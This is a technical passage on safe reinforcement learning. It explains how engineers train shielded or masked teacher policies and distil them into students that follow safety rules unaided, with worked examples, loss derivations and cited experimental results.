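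A teacher that cannot break the rule therefore needs a threshold of zero. Pranger and Könighofer used zero in another environment, where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a patrolling opponent. They calculated the risk by assuming the opponent would make the worst possible moves, not its likely ones. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent. In a slippery environment, however, a threshold of zero may rule out every action, and the shield would then have to use its fallback.

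Engineers can use the same risk values to mask risky actions before the agent chooses, or to replace a risky choice afterwards with a safer one, such as braking. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that it can bias what the agent learns, just as a safety filter can. Their software has to list every situation individually, so it only works for small environments, though engineers can shrink the model by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety.

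For larger problems, the teacher can store an escape plan. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) describes a simulated car that always keeps one verified escape manoeuvre in memory, such as an emergency stop. At each step, the car looks for a safe action that leaves a new escape manoeuvre available. If it finds none, it carries out the next step of the stored manoeuvre. So if a safe action exists at the beginning, one exists at every later step, provided the assumptions about other drivers hold.

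### Excluding continuous actions

For a steering angle, engineers have to describe a set of permitted values. The projection introduced earlier is then

$$\Phi(s,u) = \arg\min_{\tilde{u} \,\in\, U(s)} \lVert \tilde{u} - u \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the proposed action and $U(s)$ is the set of permitted actions in situation $s$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) includes an action in this set only if some policy could keep satisfying the safety constraints at all later times. This rules out dead ends, as a shield does.

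They also assume that the set is convex, meaning that every point on the line between two permitted actions is also permitted. A pillar in front of the robot breaks this assumption. The robot may pass on the left or right but must not drive straight ahead, so the permitted angles form two separate ranges, and two permitted angles may be equally near. The engineers would have to choose a side before projecting.

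Masks for continuous actions also exist. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, tested three kinds. Their *ray mask* shrinks the full range of actions towards the centre $c$ of the permitted set:

$$u' = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{permitted}}(u)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(u)}\,(u - c)$$

The two $\lambda$ values are the distances from the centre to the edge of the permitted set and to the edge of the full range, both measured in the direction of $u$. Suppose the delivery robot can steer between −30° and 30°, but stairs on its right limit it to angles between −30° and 10°. The centre of the permitted range is −10°, and to the right of it the ray mask halves every distance:

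| Proposed angle | After projection | After ray mask |
|---|---|---|
| 25° | 10° | 7.5° |
| 20° | 10° | 5° |
| 0° | 0° | −5° |

The projection leaves permitted angles unchanged but maps every forbidden angle to a single angle. The ray mask maps different proposals to different angles, but it also changes some proposals that were already permitted.

The *generator mask* represents the set of permitted actions as a centre and a list of directions, and the network outputs how far to move from the centre in each direction. The *distributional mask* works like an ordinary action mask, but over a continuous range of actions.

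Stolz and colleagues compared these masks with a simpler method that replaces each forbidden action with a random permitted one. In a navigation task with an obstacle, average return was −60 with random replacement, −20 with the ray mask, −14 with the distributional mask and 19 with the generator mask. In two tasks with simulated quadrotors, all four methods performed about equally well. On a walking robot with a power limit, random replacement scored 235, the generator mask 1,444 and the ray mask 1,942, with wide variation between runs. The distributional mask was too slow for the walking robot. It took about 170 times as much computing time there as training with no mask, while the generator mask took 1.6 times as much and the ray mask 2.7 times. The study did not include projection, so it doesn't show whether masks make better teachers than projection does.

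Finding the permitted set is often the hardest part, because nobody can test infinitely many angles. Geiger and Straehle test a sample and use a limit on how fast the safety margin can change between actions. If an angle leaves a margin of 0.5 metres in the worst case, and the margin changes by at most 0.1 metres per degree, every angle within 5° is also safe. Angles the method cannot prove safe stay forbidden, so the teacher may be more cautious than the rule requires.

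### Training with the exclusion in place

Training an ordinary policy first and adding the exclusion afterwards would take less computation, because training would need no safety calculations. The finished teacher would still obey the rule, but it might perform badly, because the exclusion can lead it into situations that did not occur in training.

Geiger and Straehle analysed this problem for a policy that learns by imitating a demonstrator. They assume that the demonstrator always acts safely and that the exclusion changes only actions the demonstrator never takes. Let $J$ be the total cost of an episode of $T$ steps, measured by the demonstrator's own standards, and let $c_{\max}$ be the highest possible cost of one step. With the exclusion in place during training,

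$$|J_{\text{during}} - J_{\text{demonstrator}}| \le 2\,\varepsilon\, T\, c_{\max}$$

With the exclusion added afterwards,

$$|J_{\text{after}} - J_{\text{demonstrator}}| \le \frac{4\,\varepsilon}{\nu}\, T^2\, c_{\max}$$

$\varepsilon$ measures how much the trained policy's situations and actions differ from the demonstrator's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It describes the policy as trained, with the exclusion on in the first formula and off in the second. The constant $\nu$ is the share of time the demonstrator spends in the rarest situation it visits. Doubling the episode length doubles the first limit and quadruples the second.

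These are upper limits, but Geiger and Straehle also construct a case in which the error grows with the square of the episode length. A demonstrator follows another car at a constant distance. The trained policy occasionally drifts too close, but it has learned to recover. An exclusion added later blocks the dangerous approach, leaving the policy no option but to pull over onto the side strip. It never visited the side strip in training, so it stays there for the rest of the episode.

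If the chance of drifting is 0.001 per step, the car spends an average of about 5 steps on the strip in a 100-step episode and about 18 in a 200-step episode. If the exclusion had been in place from the start, the car would have ended up on the strip during training, and the policy could have learned to drive it back. Each drift would then put the car on the strip for only a few steps, however long the episode lasted.

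In practice, the difference may be small. Geiger and Straehle trained policies on about 1,500 recorded highway car journeys and measured how far each policy strayed from the human driver's path over four seconds. The average distance was 0.57 to 0.60 with the exclusion in training and 0.59 to 0.60 with the exclusion added afterwards. Neither version crashed or left the road, whereas ordinary imitation without an exclusion did so in 11% to 13% of runs. Four seconds is a short time for errors to build up, so this was a mild test of the theory.

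In the Snake experiment described earlier, the agent trained without a shield did about as well as the others once it played with one. So although the theory shows that adding the exclusion late can greatly reduce performance, it may not usually do so. Training with the exclusion in place is still the better default for a teacher, especially if episodes are long or the exclusion forces unusual manoeuvres.

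### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Engineers can include a projection in training in two ways. They can treat it as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm receives the proposed action and its outcome but not the correction in between. Or they can treat it as the last layer of the policy, so that the algorithm accounts for the correction when it calculates how to change the network.

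Markgraf and colleagues compared the two and proved that the best achievable return is the same in both. They also describe a problem that both share, *action aliasing*. In the steering table, for example, proposals of 20° and 25° both become 10°. Because the outcome is the same, the algorithm cannot learn from it that 20° is closer to being permitted.

With the filter in the environment, the problem affects the *critic*, a second network that estimates the future reward of each action. Its estimates should be the same for every angle above 10°, which gives the policy no direction in which to improve. With the filter in the policy, the problem appears in the chain rule:

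$$\nabla_\theta\, \Phi(s, \pi_\theta(s)) = \nabla_u \Phi(s,u)\; \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Above 10°, changing the proposal does not change the corrected angle, so the first factor is zero and the weights get no update from this step. In problems with several action dimensions, only the part of the signal that points straight out of the permitted set disappears.

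For some algorithms, it makes no difference whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C, which samples its actions and estimates the value of situations instead of actions, makes identical updates either way. The choice matters for TD3, which always proposes a single action and relies on a critic that estimates the value of actions. In tests with TD3, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better on three of four tasks and about equally well on the fourth, balancing a pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. The likely reason is that a learned critic is never perfectly flat, so it still gives the policy some direction when the filter is in the environment, whereas a filter in the policy puts an exact zero in the chain rule.

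The usual remedy is to penalize the size of the correction, as in the drone study described earlier. When the filter is part of the policy, the equivalent is an extra term in the loss or a second critic that estimates future penalties. With these changes, at least one version with the filter in the policy matched or beat the penalized version with the filter in the environment on every task, but these versions took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The comparison used the best of four penalty strengths for each method, so an engineer who has to guess the strength may see smaller gains.

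For most teachers, a filter in the environment with a moderate penalty seems a sensible starting point. However, the penalty slightly reduced A2C's returns in a navigation task where the best safe route passes close to obstacles.

### Rules taken from the agent's own habits

If nobody has written the rule down, deriving one from what a trained agent usually does can go wrong, as Liu reports in the single-author preprint *Auditability Is Not One Property* (September 2026).

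The main task was CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and scores up to 500. Liu divided the possible situations into 256 types. An action became the rule for a type of situation if the agent had taken it there at least eight times and at least 70% of the time. During further training, a mask removed every other action in that type of situation. The program updated the rules every 50 episodes, using the agent's latest behaviour.

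Across eight training runs, the mask was active in 37% to 74% of training steps, and the policy learned nothing from those steps. As the previous section explained, a masked action's score gets no gradient. Here the mask left only one action, with a probability of exactly 1, so that action's score got no gradient either. The same happens under any shield that leaves a single option.

The program also counted masked steps as new evidence for the rules. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from steps in which the mask had dictated the action. In all eight runs, the program never retracted a rule or changed the action a rule required. It could hardly have done so, because only the actions that the mask blocked could have produced evidence against a rule.

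Average return fell from 327 without the rules to 272 with them. Three runs improved and five got worse, including all four that had reached the maximum of 500 without the rules. In one run, the network scored 486 on its own and 96 when the rules overrode it. On a second task, every agent had the lowest possible score with or without the rules, so that task gives no evidence about their effect on performance.

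Liu's rules were habits, not safety rules, and eight runs on one simple task are not much evidence about average performance. But the feedback loop doesn't depend on the task. Any mask trained on data it has filtered can make its own mistakes permanent. If engineers have to learn a rule from data, they should test the blocked actions in a simulator from time to time, keep those results separate from the masked data, and allow the program to drop a rule.

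Han and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this problem. Its labels come from violations of a stated constraint, not from the agent's preferences, and its formulas share facts, so the outcome of one action provides evidence about others. When they trained it on a single forbidden move, it lowered the probabilities of four related moves.

### Accepting the teacher

Before recording any examples for a student, engineers should run the finished teacher with its exclusion on and check the following:

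- Violations. A separate program should check every executed action against the rule, since reusing the mask's own code would repeat its errors. With exact facts and a threshold of zero, there should be no violations. With a higher threshold there may be some, and the student should not copy them.
- Steps with no permitted action. Each of these is a dead end that the look-ahead missed or that the environment made unavoidable. The fallback action may be the best one available, but it is not an example of following the rule.
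- Task performance, compared with an agent trained without the rule. Some loss may be the price of obeying it. In the highway experiment, policies with the exclusion strayed about a quarter to a third further from the human driver's path than ordinary imitators did, but they never crashed. A larger loss may mean that the permitted set is too small or that training failed.
- How often the exclusion had to act. For a mask, this is the average forbidden mass before masking. For a projection, it is the share of steps with a correction and the size of the corrections. A high figure means that the network depends on the exclusion, so its raw outputs are unsuitable for copying, and the mask may be hiding tendencies that a student could pick up. A figure close to zero can mean that the teacher has learned the rule, or that it never goes near the stairs and its records contain almost nothing about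 how to behave there.

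## Choosing what the student copies

Engineers can train the student to match either the action the teacher took in each situation or the probabilities the teacher gave to every action. If they use the probabilities, they also have to choose which policy comes first in the divergence that compares the two. These choices affect how much training lowers the student's probability of taking forbidden actions.

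### Copying the chosen action

The simplest target is the action the teacher took, $a^*$. The usual loss is the *cross-entropy*, $-\ln p(a^*)$, where $p$ is the student's probability. Its gradient on the score $l_i$ is

$$p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = a^*]$$

and training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. Suppose the student robot gives each of its four actions a probability of 0.25 at the top of the stairs, and the masked teacher turned left there. The gradient is −0.75 for turning left and 0.25 for each of the other three actions. The score for driving forward therefore falls, whereas masked policy-gradient training gives it no signal at all.

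However, the scores for turning right and waiting fall by the same amount, even though the rule permits both. A single example doesn't show the student which alternatives were forbidden; that becomes clear only over many visits, when the teacher sometimes turns right or waits but never drives forward.

Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, splits the cross-entropy into a part for the rule and a part for the teacher's preferences. With $m$ as the forbidden mass,

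$$-\ln p(a^*) = \underbrace{-\ln(1-m)}_{\text{rule}} \; \underbrace{-\ln \frac{p(a^*)}{1-m}}_{\text{preference}}$$

The preference part is the loss the student would have with a mask on. In Kim's example, a language model chooses between three tokens (words or parts of words). It gives 0.3 to the correct token, 0.3 to another permitted token and 0.4 to a forbidden one:

| Part | Loss | Gradient, correct | Gradient, other permitted | Gradient, forbidden |
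|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.511 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Preference | 0.693 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.204 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Only the rule part acts on the forbidden token. Kim leaves this part out of training so that the network can use its whole capacity for the preferences, which works if a mask will always be available. Distillation has the opposite aim, because a student that will act without a mask needs the rule part.

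### Copying all the probabilities

If the engineers have recorded the teacher's probabilities $q$, they can use the KL divergence with the teacher first, known as *forward KL*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

A forbidden action has $q_i = 0$ and adds nothing to this sum, so it may seem that the loss ignores it. But any probability the student gives to forbidden actions is missing from the permitted ones. Let $p'_i = p_i/(1-m)$ be the student's probabilities after masking. Replacing $p_i$ with $(1-m)\,p'_i$ gives

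$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p') - \ln(1-m)$$

These are again a preference part and a rule part. If the teacher is the student's own policy with a mask, then $q = p'$, the preference part is zero, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\ln(1-m)$$

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the same result for language models. The masked copy is therefore the closest policy to the original, by this measure, that never takes a forbidden action, so a student that copies its own masked policy makes the smallest change needed to avoid forbidden actions.

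The gradient of forward KL on each score is $p_i - q_i$. For a forbidden action, this is simply the student's probability of taking it. At the stairs, the loss is $-\ln 0.75 = 0.288$, and one training step of size 1 has this effect:

| Action | Student | Teacher | Gradient | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive forward | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Each other action | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.083 | 0.27 |

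If the teacher picks the three permitted actions equally often, the cross-entropy gradients from its individual choices average out to the gradient from its full probabilities. Training the student on the full probabilities therefore has the same average effect with less noise, which is useful for situations that appear only a few times in the records.

The teacher should be a frozen copy of the masked policy, so that the preference part preserves the balance between permitted actions. If the teacher changes with the student, the preference part is always zero, and the rule part raises the probabilities of likely permitted actions faster than those of unlikely ones. For example, if a student gives two permitted actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 and the forbidden action 0.4, a single step of size 1 increases the ratio between the permitted actions from 5 to about 6.5.

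### Putting the student first

With the student first, the divergence becomes *reverse KL*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is infinite whenever the teacher gives an action zero probability and the student does not, so it cannot be used with a masked teacher as it stands. The usual fix is to replace the teacher's zeros with a small floor, as Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation*, do when they distil language models. The floor has a large influence on the result. For the robot at the stairs:

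| Loss | Value | Gradient on driving forward | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.288 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Reverse KL, floor 0.001 | 1.17 | 1.09 | 0.07 |
| Reverse KL, floor 0.00000001 | 4.04 | 3.25 | 0.004 |

Reverse KL lowers the student's probability of forbidden actions much faster, especially when the floor (the minimum probability the teacher gives those actions) is low. But the loss is lowest when the student's probability equals the floor, so a floor of 0.001 teaches the robot to drive at the stairs once per thousand decisions on average.

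The two orders also treat permitted actions differently. Suppose the teacher chooses equally often among three permitted actions, and the student always picks one of them, turning left. Reverse KL is then only 1.10, while forward KL is infinite. The student still obeys the rule, but a robot that only turns left may never deliver its parcel.

### The forbidden mass that remains

The gradient of forward KL on a forbidden score equals the action's probability, so training pushes less and less as it succeeds. In the four-action example, each step of size 1 widens the gap between the permitted scores and the forbidden one by $\tfrac{4}{3}m$. When $m$ is small, it shrinks in about the same proportion:

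$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx -\frac{4}{3}\,m^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{4t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps. Each further factor of ten costs about ten times as much training:

| Forbidden mass | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73 |
| 0.001 | about 750 |
| 0.0001 | about 7,500 |

These figures assume plain gradient descent on the scores for one situation. Training may be faster with optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge small gradients, and slower when a network has to fit many situations at once. Reverse KL also slows down as the forbidden mass shrinks, because its gradient shrinks too. With the lower floor, its gradient at a forbidden mass of 0.001 is about 11 times that of forward KL.

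Summing the loss from the remaining mass, $-\ln(1-m)$, over an episode's decisions gives minus the logarithm of the chance of getting through them without a violation. With a loss of 0.001 per decision, the robot has only a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without ever driving at the stairs.

In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) conclude that a strict guarantee requires checking outputs during use, because a softmax never reaches exactly zero. They propose sampling from the trained model until an output passes. Training then only reduces the number of attempts. An agent that puts probability 0.25 on forbidden actions needs 1.33 attempts on average, and one that puts 0.001 on them almost never needs a second. For a single decision, resampling until an action passes has the same effect as masking the forbidden actions.

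### Giving the rule more weight

One way to speed up training is to give the rule part of the loss extra weight. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed adding a weighted term to the ordinary loss. Before it is multiplied by the weight $w$, the term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's output satisfies a rule, which for a rule about actions is $-\ln(1-m)$. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) notes that the usual cross-entropy for language models is the special case in which only one exact text satisfies the rule.

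Computing the extra term requires a test for permitted actions but no teacher. Engineers could therefore apply the rule in situations where they have no record of the teacher, much as Xu and colleagues used their term to learn from images without labels. If $w = 9$, the rule part has ten times its original weight, and the robot's forbidden mass falls to 0.001 in about the time it previously took to reach 0.01.

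The right weight depends on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) added such a term to policy-gradient training in three simple games, with weights between 0 and 5. Weights of about 0.1 to 1 generally gave the fewest violations and the best returns, and higher weights made both worse. With accurate sensors, agents that used both the shield and the term had 11% fewer violations during training than agents with only the shield, and 25% fewer than agents with only the term.

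These agents kept their shield, so the results are only indirect evidence about a student without one. Yang and colleagues also calculate the term from the probabilities after shielding, which makes sense there because their shield uses degrees of risk. A mask that simply allows or forbids each action would make the term zero at every step, so a distilled student has to learn from its own unmasked probabilities.

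Too much weight can also make the student avoid an action where the rule permits it, because the network shares its weights between situations, as Zabounidis and colleagues found for agents trained without a mask. Take again the robot whose score for driving forward is a single weight times "clear floor ahead", which is 1 in the corridor and 0.9 at the stairs. Its masked teacher drives forward with a probability of 0.87 in the corridor and 0 at the stairs. A student with the same single weight cannot match both. These are the best compromises under forward KL, if the robot is in the two places equally often:

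| Weight on the rule part | Drives forward in the corridor | Drives forward at the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With the higher weight, the robot hardly moves in the corridor and still drives toward the stairs in 9% of decisions. This student needs a feature that distinguishes the corridor from the stairs.

Learning the rule therefore takes network capacity. Kim considers rules that can permit any set of $k$ tokens from a vocabulary of at least $2k+1$, and proves how wide the last layer before the scores must be to represent every possible preference. The minimum width is $k-1$ if a mask enforces the rule and $2k$ if the network has to enforce it. Kim tested this with a small language model that had to choose from 61 variable names, 12 of which were permitted. With the mask included in training, the loss was within 0.0004 of the best possible value at a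 width of 11, the theoretical minimum. Without the mask, the loss was 0.18 above the best value at a width of 32 and 0.05 above it at 64. A gap of 0.05 could mean that the model puts up to about 5% of its probability on forbidden tokens, on average.

This rule was demanding because the permitted names changed from one example to the next. The staircase rule needs far less capacity. Even so, a student's network should be at least as large as its teacher's, since the student has to learn both the teacher's preferences and a rule that a mask enforced for the teacher.

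### Choosing the most probable action

The student can also deal with the remaining probability mass by always taking its most probable action, but it then loses any useful randomness. Spigler (2025), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, tested students this way in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. In Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, agents that always took their most probable action tended to get stuck and scored lower, so Spigler let them sample actions instead.

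A compromise is to discard every action whose probability is below a threshold, such as 1%, and sample from the rest. Training then only has to bring forbidden actions below the threshold, which took 73 steps in the example above. Rare but useful actions may also be discarded. Neither method helps a student that mistakes the landing for a corridor.

### Adding a reward to the imitation

Some methods train the student on the task's reward while it imitates the teacher. Spigler's objective is the usual policy-gradient objective minus $\lambda$ times the forward KL. Students with a quarter of the teacher's parameters reached 93% of its score on unseen Procgen levels, compared with 78% for students that only imitated. Higher values of $\lambda$ made students learn somewhat faster, while lower values let them outperform their teachers more.

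Spigler's games have no forbidden actions. When breaking the rule pays, a student that outperforms its teacher may be doing so by breaking the rule. In a policy-gradient step, the reward pushes the forbidden action's score up by $p_f A_f$, where $p_f$ is the action's probability and $A_f$ is how much better it is than the student's average choice. The forward KL pushes it down by $\lambda p_f$, so the net change is

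$$p_f\,(A_f - \lambda)$$

The score falls only if $\lambda$ is greater than the advantage of breaking the rule. Suppose taking the stairs earns a reward of 5 and each permitted action earns 0. With $\lambda = 1$, training settles at a policy that takes the stairs with probability 0.8. That probability goes to zero only when $\lambda$ is 5 or more.

Reverse KL is much more robust here. With a floor of 0.00000001 and $\lambda = 1$, the best policy takes the stairs with a probability of about 0.0000015, but this rises to 0.13 with a floor of 0.001. Training is also harder to keep stable with reverse KL, and Spigler's method needs an additional limit on the size of its updates when it uses reverse KL.

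Zimmer and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a budget, because a good value of $\lambda$ is hard to guess and may change during training. The student earns the task reward as long as its total reverse KL in the episode stays within the budget, and receives a large penalty once it goes over. They report that this kept students within the budget more often than fixed weights did. But the budget treats all differences from the teacher alike, so the student can use it for forbidden actions. With the lower floor, a budget of 0.1 for a single decision would allow a forbidden mass of about 0.008. If breaking the rule increases the task reward, it seems safer to leave out the reward term or to give no reward for violations.

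### Regressing toward safe continuous actions

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's. This loss doesn't measure whether the student breaks the rule. If the teacher steers at 10°, the largest safe angle, a student that steers at 11° has the same loss as one that steers at 9°, even though only 11° breaks the rule.

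Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, add separate training steps that correct only unsafe actions. They start from an expert's demonstrations, which may themselves be unsafe, and a safety filter. Training repeats this cycle:

1. Take one gradient step toward the expert's actions.
2. Compute the student's own actions and project each one onto the safe set.
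3. Take a gradient step toward the projected actions. An action that is already safe is its own target, so it adds nothing to this step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, with more repetitions as training goes on.

After training, the student acts without the filter.

The obvious alternative is to add a penalty to the imitation loss, equal to $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the safe set. If the expert's action is unsafe, this always leaves some violation. For example, if the expert steers at 20° and the limit is 10°, the combined loss is lowest at $(20 + 10\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ degrees, which is 15° for $\lambda = 1$ and still 10.1° for $\lambda = 99$. Larger weights also require smaller training steps. If the engineers use separate safety steps instead, they can get closer to the limit by adding more safety steps to each cycle. When each imitation step covers a tenth of the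 remaining distance to 20° and each safety step halves the excess over 10°, the angle settles at 10.9° with one safety step per cycle and at 10.004° with eight.

Cao and Borrelli also compare two ways to set the targets in step 2. The student can keep the same projected actions for a whole block of safety steps, or recompute them before each one. Fixed targets work in theory only if the network can reproduce them exactly, which is unlikely when it has to fit thousands of situations. With recomputed targets, each step only has to move the actions roughly toward the safe set.

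The main test used a simulated car on an L-shaped race track. The expert was a controller that plans ahead using a model of the car, and the filter accepted an action only if the car could then brake and steer back to the centre line without leaving the track. After training, each student drove without the filter from 120 starting positions for up to 80 seconds. An episode counted as a violation if the car left the track or turned too far from the track's direction.

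| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with permanent filter | 0% | 5.219 |
| Student of the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Student of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 10$ | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Penalty, best weight ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Safety steps, fixed targets | 6.1% | 5.142 |
| Safety steps, recomputed targets | 1.0% | 5.139 |

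The filtered expert is a rule-constrained teacher, so the table allows a rare direct comparison between a permanent filter and a student trained to copy its output. The teacher never broke the rule, but the student did in one episode out of 15. Safety steps with recomputed targets reduced this to one in 100 and made the car slightly faster than the filtered expert. By comparison, two versions of a penalty whose weight adjusted automatically during training had violations in 13% and 16% of episodes.

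The result was fairly consistent across the six training runs, with no violations in four of them and 2 and 5 in 120 episodes in the other two. The method still has a weight, which sets the size of the safety steps, but it only has to be large enough. With weights of 1 or less, violations rose to 13%, while a weight of 100 worked about as well as 10. The main drawback is extra training time, since each imitation step came with up to eight safety steps, each calling the filter. Giving the penalty method the same number of filter calls reduced its violations at $\lambda = 10$ only to 5.7%.

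However, the theory does not explain the improvement. It assumes that safety steps mostly change unsafe actions, but in the race only about 7% of the student's actions in these steps needed correcting, and around 90% of the change affected actions that were already safe. Most of the benefit of the new loss seems to have come from the situations it led the student to visit. The expert labelled situations that the student reached while driving, so a safer student collected different examples. When Cao and Borrelli trained new students by plain imitation on the examples from a run with safety steps, 3.6% of episodes had a violation, compared with 31% for students trained on the examples from a plain imitation run.

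## Choosing the situations and information the student learns from

Even with a well-chosen loss, a student can break a rule that its teacher never breaks. It may reach situations the teacher's records do not cover, or it may lack information the teacher used, and more training on the same records does not fix either problem.

### What a careful teacher leaves out

A masked teacher stays away from danger, so its records contain few examples of how to act near it. Suppose the delivery robot's teacher spends one step in 1,000 near the top of the stairs. A student that is always wrong there but copies the teacher perfectly everywhere else has an error rate of 0.001 on those records. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned the rule.

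Recordings of careful experts have the same weakness. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Guided Online Distillation* that real driving data rarely contain dangerous cases such as collisions, so a policy trained on them is reliable only near the situations they cover. In simulated navigation tasks, they compared policies that only imitated recordings with small policies that also practised in the environment. A larger policy trained on the recordings controlled the first part of each practice run, and the small policy lost reward for unsafe behaviour.

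The experts in the recordings kept within the cost limits, but the policies trained to imitate them did much worse. In a task with a simulated car, the average safety cost was 41.4 for plain imitation, 17.5 for practice without a guide and 3.2 for practice with one. In a task where a simple robot had to reach a goal, the costs were 16.7, 10.5 and 8.3, but another method that practised without a guide reached 8.5. Practice helped in both tasks, while the guide made a clear difference only in the first. The small policies learned from penalties, not from a teacher's labels, so these results are indirect evidence about distillation.

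### How errors compound

A single mistake can take the student into an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting limit on the student's extra cost grows with the square of the episode length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it as

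$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of an episode of $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 per step. The teacher is $\pi^*$ and the student is $\pi$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of the student's decisions that differ from the teacher's, measured in situations the teacher reaches.

If we count only violations, a masked teacher's total is 0. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 per step, the student's average is at most 10 violations per episode. This is because the student has roughly a 10% chance of making a mistake during the episode, and an early mistake could lead to violations on nearly all 100 steps.

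This is a worst case, but errors can come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example in which a model predicts a sequence, with each prediction depending on the previous one. With the same numbers, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes per sequence, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later predictions.

A better limit applies if the student has a low error rate in the situations that it reaches itself:

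$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

The constant $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With an error rate of 0.001, the limits on the extra cost are:

| Episode length | Error measured in the teacher's situations | Error measured in the student's situations, $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 10 | 0.1 |
| 200 steps | 40 | 0.2 |

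The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because a student with an error rate of 0.001 on the teacher's records may have a much higher one in the situations its own actions lead to, which is why it needs training there. The value of $u$ also depends on whether mistakes are reversible. It is small if the teacher could steer the robot back to the corridor within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ if the robot ends up at the bottom of the stairs and every remaining step counts as a failure. When $u$ equals $T$, the two limits are the same.

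### Training where the student goes

*Off-policy distillation* trains the student on situations that the teacher reached. *On-policy distillation* trains it on situations that the student reached, using what the teacher would do there as the label. Developers also use on-policy distillation for language models. The classic version is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues introduced. With a masked teacher, it works as follows:

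1. The teacher drives. The engineers record each situation with the teacher's action or action probabilities, and train a first student on these records.
2. The student drives. In each situation, the program also runs the masked teacher and records what it would have done, but the robot carries out the student's action.
3. The engineers add the new records to all the earlier ones and train a new student on the whole collection.
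4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the student that performs best in validation runs.

Suppose the first student drifts to within half a metre of the stairs, where the teacher never went, and is about to drive forward. The program computes the mask from the robot's position, so the label still gives driving forward a probability of zero. The next student can then train on an example that corrects this mistake.

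The teacher can also choose some or all of the actions in the early rounds, for example all of them in the first round, half in the second and a quarter in the third. This keeps the records from filling up with situations that only a very poor student would reach. Ross and colleagues report that having the teacher choose actions only in the first round often works best in practice.

Their theory guarantees that after enough rounds, at least one of the students comes close to the better limit. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The error rate in this guarantee is that of the best single policy on all the collected situations, so the guarantee is of little use if no policy of the student's kind can match the labels.

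The labels also have to be good. The mask reliably excludes forbidden actions, but the teacher's network may never have trained on states half a metre from the stairs, so its ranking of turning left, turning right and waiting could be arbitrary there. Starting some of the teacher's training episodes near the stairs would fix this.

Spigler tested how a poor teacher affects a student by adding random noise to the teachers' weights. On four Atari games, the damaged teachers scored 34% of their original score. Students that only imitated them reached 40% when the teacher collected the data and 46% when the student did, so having the student collect the data made up for the poor teaching only slightly.

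### Student-collected and teacher-collected data

Spigler compared the two sources of data using undamaged teachers in 11 Atari games and four Procgen games. The table gives the students' scores as a percentage of their teachers'. These students only imitated their teachers, without the added reward described in the previous section.

| Student's network | Atari, teacher's data | Atari, student's data | Procgen, teacher's data | Procgen, student's data |
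|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the teacher's | 86% | 94% | 72% | 78% |
| Same size | 100% | 107% | 84% | 88% |
| Larger | 107% | 109% | 91% | 96% |

Student-collected data gave higher scores in all six comparisons, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap each time. In four simulated robot tasks, the source of the data made almost no difference.

Spigler also found that students trained on the teacher's data quickly matched the teacher's score while the teacher was choosing the actions, but performed worse when they acted alone. In the table, these students fall short of their teachers in Procgen and, with the smaller network, in Atari. Engineers who test a student only on the teacher's records could miss such a shortfall.

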